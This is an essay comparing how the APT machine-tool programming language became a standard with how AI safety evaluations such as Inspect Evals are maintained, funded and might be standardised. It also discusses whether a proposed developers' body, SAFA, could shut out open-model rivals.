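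The neglect was already affecting users, who included staff at the AI Security Institute and CAISI. Some did not trust the evaluations and rechecked them themselves, which wasted much of the effort that sharing was supposed to save. Changes to outside software caused other faults. Some evaluations stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of a package they relied on. According to the bid, such changes could also alter an evaluation's behavior without anyone noticing, which is worse than a crash because it can produce a false score.

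Individual grant-makers supplied the $50,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, thought a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The collection was popular with the organisations that used it, but as with APT, this did not lead to a budget for repairs.

By spring 2026 Inspect Evals had more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers decided that keeping them all in one package was "not sustainable". According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, thorough checks made the evaluations more reliable but discouraged people from submitting them, and a change that suited one evaluation could break another. Since 8 May 2026, anyone who writes a new evaluation must keep the code in their own repository, and Inspect Evals only lists the evaluation and tells users how to install it.

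APT moved in the other direction, from many plants to one centre. Its programs had to work together, so somebody had to look after the whole system. Evaluations can run separately, so it is practical for each author to maintain their own. But an author may finish a research project, move on and stop repairing the test. The register's quality checks flag many problems for users but do not keep most faulty evaluations off the list.

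The maintainers have also become more selective about help with the older evaluations. According to the release notes for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, the project now accepts changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Other users can report a fault and upload a test log that shows it. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection. One evaluation does not run on the two newest Python versions the notes cover, because it needs a package that the project installs only for older versions.

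AI may make some of this work easier. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says that a language model gives each proposed change a first review. It encourages contributors to use coding agents but requires a person to review and test the code before submitting it. The guide also favours tests that frontier models have not yet mastered.

Arcadia Impact's bid gives a rough idea of the cost. With the extra $50,000, Arcadia Impact expected to spend £90,000 on about three full-time staff over three months. At that rate, a year would cost £360,000 (nearly $500,000), or about £4,000 for each of the 90 or so evaluations then in the collection. The annual total is about a sixth of the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. It would pay for repairs and some improvements, but not for regularly writing new items. Adding the $800,000 for replacing a 1,000-item test four times a year brings the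 total to about $1.3 million, which the Forum's members could easily afford.

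## How did APT become a standard, and whom did it leave out?

The aircraft makers treated APT as their standard long before a standards body approved it. By 1957 the Air Force was buying machine tools with four kinds of control system that differed in almost every respect. The AIA wanted plants to be able to exchange work, so it set out to choose one kind of control tape and one programming language.

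*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history of industrial automation first published in 1984, describes how the AIA settled on punched tape in 1959. Two years earlier, magnetic-tape controls had been the most popular. Critics from the Electrical Industries Association objected that only a computer could prepare tape in the chosen format. The AIA's panel answered that "normally any standardization hurts someone initially", but that the benefits far outweighed the harm.

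APT replaced many competing part-programming languages. Ross estimated that people had been using more than forty before it. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the four control systems, recalled that many programmers did not want to give up a simple program they knew for a complicated one that often failed. Management in the aircraft plants made them switch. Between 1961 and 1966, APT accounted for more than 30 per cent of the load on the large IBM computers in those plants.

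### Sixteen years to a formal standard

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) published its first APT standard, X3.37, in 1974. New editions followed in 1977, 1980, 1987, 1995 and 1999.

| Year | Event | Years since the 1958 trial version |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | First published description of APT in formal notation | 5 |
| 1974 | First US standard | 16 |
| 1985 | International standard for the language | 27 |
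| 1999 | Last edition of the US standard | 41 |
| 2015 | Withdrawal of the US standard | 57 |

The last edition, ANSI's *Information Technology* (1999), has 474 pages. It covers the statements a part programmer can write and a common format for the resulting file of cutter positions. ANSI's stated purpose was to let people use the same part programs on many kinds of computer and the same cutter files on many kinds of manufacturing equipment.

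The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took a looser approach. ISO's *Numerical control of machines* (1985) defines a "reference language" from which suppliers are expected to implement only the parts that suit them. As a result, two suppliers could both follow the standard and still be unable to run each other's part programs. Companion standards cover the file of cutter positions and the commands for postprocessors.

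Fortran and COBOL became standards before APT, although the language catalogue at hopl.info calls APT the first language to become an ANSI standard. ANSI's predecessors approved a Fortran standard in 1966 and a COBOL standard in 1968. The organisation adopted the name ANSI only in 1969, which may explain the claim. Even counting only standards issued under that name, it is doubtful that APT was first, since a revised COBOL standard appeared in 1974, the same year as APT's.

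The lack of a precise description can explain only the first five years of the sixteen-year delay, because *A description of the APT language* provided one in 1963. A more likely reason is that the members already shared a program. Two plants with the same punched cards did not need a document to know what a statement meant. A formal standard became more useful once computer makers and other companies were selling their own versions.

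### One language, many versions

By 1974 APT had grown into a family of languages. The website hopl.info lists 18 languages and systems that descended from it or drew on it. IBM wrote ADAPT, under an Air Force contract, for companies whose computers were too small for APT. UNIAPT, from the American company United Computing, ran on minicomputers, which cost even less. In Germany, the universities of Aachen, Berlin and Stuttgart developed EXAPT ("extended subset of APT"). Its first version, for drilling and simple milling, became available in 1967. EXAPT could also help choose tools and cutting conditions, which APT left to the part programmer.

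Each version met a need, but having several made it harder for plants to exchange programs. A plant with full APT might run a program written for a smaller version after a few changes, but a plant with the smaller version could not run a program that relied on features its version lacked.

Plants that used identical copies of APT had trouble too, because they used different postprocessors. *Guidelines for Exchangeable APT Data Packages* (Smith, 1980) describes a project by the US National Bureau of Standards at five Air Force maintenance centres. The centres had 39 postprocessors, of which 28 were substantially different. A programmer wrote the same spindle-speed instruction as `SPINDL/1000, CLW, HIGH` for one machine and `SPINDL/RANGE, HIGH, RPM, 1000` for another, and each machine's postprocessor rejected the other's wording.

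When a statement was rejected, the programmer at least knew that something was wrong. Some postprocessors ignored commands they could not carry out and gave no warning, so the programmer believed the tape was good. The command `GOHOME` worked on several machines but produced different movements. This was an example of the problem Carlberg of Boeing had raised more than twenty years earlier, in 1957, when he told Ross that shared definitions mattered far more than shared words.

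The 1980 edition of the ANSI standard covered much of this vocabulary but left gaps, so the Air Force made additions. A specification from the National Bureau of Standards marks the words that went beyond the standard and others whose numerical codes differed from it. The project had to make these departures so that APT programs would be portable.

Smith's solution was to standardise what each command had to achieve. Every postprocessor had to accept the same statements, interpret them the same way and report any it could not carry out. If a machine had no automatic tool changer, for example, the postprocessor stopped the spindle and identified the tool for the operator to fit. In a demonstration, programmers ran one part program on three different machines by changing only two statements, which identified the machine and the part's position.

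The centres' roughly 32 programmers spent about 6 per cent of their programming time in 1979 rewriting programs because the intended machine was unavailable. The project's steering group expected overall efficiency to rise by 23 per cent, but most of that figure came from the group's own estimates.

### Noble's case against APT

Noble argued that Air Force money had entrenched a system that suited large contractors and burdened everyone else. The Air Force wanted to make very complex parts and to move work quickly between plants in an emergency. APT could meet both needs, but it required a large computer and highly trained programmers. Most metalworking firms had neither, since they were small shops that made simpler parts to order.

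Two cases support his claim that APT crowded out simpler methods. In March 1958 the AIA's subcommittee examined a part made with a program for the Alwac, a smaller computer. Representatives of Boeing and Northrop thought it came close to meeting Air Force requirements. An AIA report found that small companies might be able to afford the system, and that it had some programming features APT did not yet have. The report recommended financial support for Alwac. Some members feared that every company with an idea but no money would then ask for help, so the AIA decided to urge support for small and medium-sized computers without naming a supplier. MIT refused Alwac's request for information about APT.

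The other case is NUFORM, a language that described parts with numbers instead of English-like words. In a 1974 comparison for the US Army, it was the easiest language to learn and took a third to a half as long as APT for the same parts. Its developer, A. S. Thomas, said he had offered to put NUFORM in the public domain if the government paid for its development, but the Defense Department turned him down. According to Noble, Thomas also lost contracts despite bidding lower, because he did not use APT.

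Thomas was selling a competing product, so he had an interest in blaming APT. He also cited a government survey of 178 firms in which 0.3 per cent had numerical control. That figure cannot be right as Noble reports it, because 0.3 per cent of 178 is about half a firm. The Army's comparison is better evidence because Thomas did not conduct it.

### Replies to Noble

J. Francis Reintjes, who had directed the MIT laboratory, published his own history, *Numerical Control* (1991), which follows the technique from a futuristic idea to its use in mass production. Its eventual success is good evidence against the charge that MIT produced an expensive failure, but Noble objected mainly to how few could use the technology in its first decades. Reintjes had been cautious on that question in the 1950s, conceding in a passage Noble quotes that detailed cost comparisons with conventional machining were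 "extremely difficult to make".

Historians disagreed about Noble's book. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, reports that Carroll Pursell expected the book to become a classic, while David Brody called its approach dogmatic. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble had neglected economic explanations. His objection matters here because the high price of computers could have kept small shops from using APT whatever the Air Force did.

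A toolmaker, B. Kuttner, made a more practical objection in The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He wrote that small shops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts, and he put the share of numerically controlled machines in small shops at about 90 per cent. In his experience, the new machines worked well only under an experienced machinist.

The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that he had seen no other figures to support this. A 1983 survey found that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of the numerically controlled equipment and 60 per cent of all machine tools, so smaller plants were no longer behind in proportion to their size. By Noble's own figure, shops with fewer than a hundred employees owned only 22 per cent of the equipment in 1973. If the two surveys counted in the same way,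 the smaller plants' share had nearly doubled in ten years.

### Which of Noble's claims hold up?

Of Noble's claims, the best supported is that government contracts entrenched APT. He quotes clauses that required part programs in the latest version of the language. The National Academies describe a similar influence in the machine-tool industry, where the Defense Department bought few machines itself but affected suppliers through its demands on prime contractors. The APT requirements seem to date from after the language's first years, when Northrop could still choose a Bendix computer for military work. Later contracts could therefore make APT hard to avoid even if the Air Force did not impose it at the start.

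Noble is partly right that the project was closed to outsiders. Its 1959 rules let them join only if they supplied a programmer and had access to a suitable computer. Noble adds that the later programme in Chicago charged a large fee, and he cites Paul Stockmann of the toolmaker Pittler, who said that German manufacturers had been excluded. But Carter lists European corporations among the Chicago programme's supporters, so the exclusion was not complete.

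The claim about simpler methods needs more qualification, because Air Force backing did not stop most customers from buying simpler machines. APT was most valuable for contouring, in which the cutter follows a continuous path, but many jobs needed only a machine that moved to a point and drilled a hole. Rosenberg found that these simpler machines outsold contouring machines by about ten to one in the 1960s, even though no Air Force programme promoted them.

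It may have delayed them. Bendix executives admitted that the company had focused on aerospace and done poorly with simpler controls until it changed course in 1965. A small shop that wanted government work on complex parts also had less choice than one might infer from the sales figures. But Noble does not show that Alwac or NUFORM would have succeeded with more money, and the Air Force did pay for ADAPT, a version of APT for smaller computers.

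He describes the position of small shops correctly, but his explanation of its cause is less convincing. In 1971, 95 per cent of small businesses in the industry had no numerically controlled machine tools. The Small Business Administration had offered loans of up to 85 per cent of a machine's price, but it made only 66 in three years. Small firms were also short of trained staff and worried about electronics and the slow return on their investment. APT probably made these problems worse for shops that needed contouring, but it did not create all of them.

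### How formal standards could help AI testing

The sixteen-year wait for the first APT standard was workable because the language changed slowly, but an AI test may not last two years. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after helping to release it in August 2024. Even revisions to the APT standard came at least three years apart, which would be too slow for tests with that lifespan.

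The formal bodies now working on AI have mostly chosen subjects that change more slowly than test items:

- **ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)** have had a joint AI committee since 2017. Their ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet them without reaching any particular score on a safety test. An earlier technical specification deals with measuring the performance of systems that sort things into categories.
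- **The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)**, the US agency that houses CAISI, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. In 2025 it outlined a possible standard for testing and evaluation, and in January 2026 it issued draft advice on running automated benchmarks of language models.
- **The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC** received a request from the European Commission in May 2023 for standards to support the EU's AI Act. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. These standards are mainly for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, while a separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models.

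None of these documents gives competing developers a common set of tests for dangerous abilities. It is sensible to leave such tests out of a formal standard, because publishing the test items would spoil many of them. But management rules alone would not make two companies' scores comparable.

APT's history suggests a middle course, in which a standard fixes the rules of a test but not its items. The standard could define what counts as solving a task, how many attempts a model gets, which settings a tester must report and a common format for the test log. These rules could last for years while an independent maintainer replaced the items every few months.

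The Air Force's rule for postprocessors would be especially worth copying. Suppose a tester limits how much text each model may produce, but the software that connects to one company's model ignores the limit without warning. The score will still look believable, even though that model had an unfair advantage. A standard could require the software to apply the limit or an equivalent, or else mark the result as not comparable.

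The ISO standard for APT is looser than a standard for AI safety tests should be. If developers could choose which parts of a testing standard to follow, they could all claim to comply while running different tests. A small required core would be more useful than a long list of options.

### Could SAFA shut out rivals?

Formal standards bodies are slow partly because they have to consult many people. Under ISO's rules in 1985, any interested member body could be represented on a technical committee, and a standard needed approval from at least 75 per cent of those voting. APT went through this process only after the aircraft makers had been using it for more than 25 years, which was far too late for consultation to help Alwac.

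SAFA would also choose its methods before a formal standard existed. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to join its first round, and this had already raised fears that they would have little say in the standards. According to Li, the answer to those fears is that coverage would depend on capability, so SAFA's standards could also apply to a developer's model that later reached the threshold.

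At first, being left out might even be an advantage. Meta could release a model while Google waited for SAFA's results. But if large customers or the government began to insist on SAFA's approval, outsiders would have to meet rules that their competitors had written, much as small suppliers had to meet contracts that specified APT.

A capability threshold is fair in one important respect, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous whoever built it. But the same rule can be a heavier burden for a small company. If an assessment costs $1 million, it would take 0.01 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 5 per cent at one that earns $20 million. Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but one might reach the threshold by improving somebody else's open model.

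Open models raise a harder problem because users can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A careful assessor would have to test such a model without its safeguards, while a closed model might pass because of filters on its developer's computers. Stricter treatment of open models would therefore not prove that SAFA was protecting its founders. Giving closed models credit for filters that testers could easily bypass would be more suspicious.

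SAFA could reduce the danger by specifying the evidence it needs and accepting more than one test. The government could have done this with machined parts by setting the tolerance and letting suppliers choose their programming language, since an inspector could measure the result. SAFA has no comparable physical check, so it would have to find out whether an outsider's test was as demanding as its own. It could run both tests on several models it had already assessed and see whether the tests identified the same dangers.

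A company that SAFA unfairly shut out might turn to antitrust law, but Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, doubts that the government will apply it consistently. She notes that the FTC revealed an investigation into several signatories of the White House accord the morning after they signed it. In her view, the administration can tolerate the cooperation it likes and threaten the rest. Meta signed the accord, so it can attend the accord's meetings on standards even if SAFA leaves it out of the first round. Smaller open-model developers are not assured a place in those meetings or in SAFA's first round.
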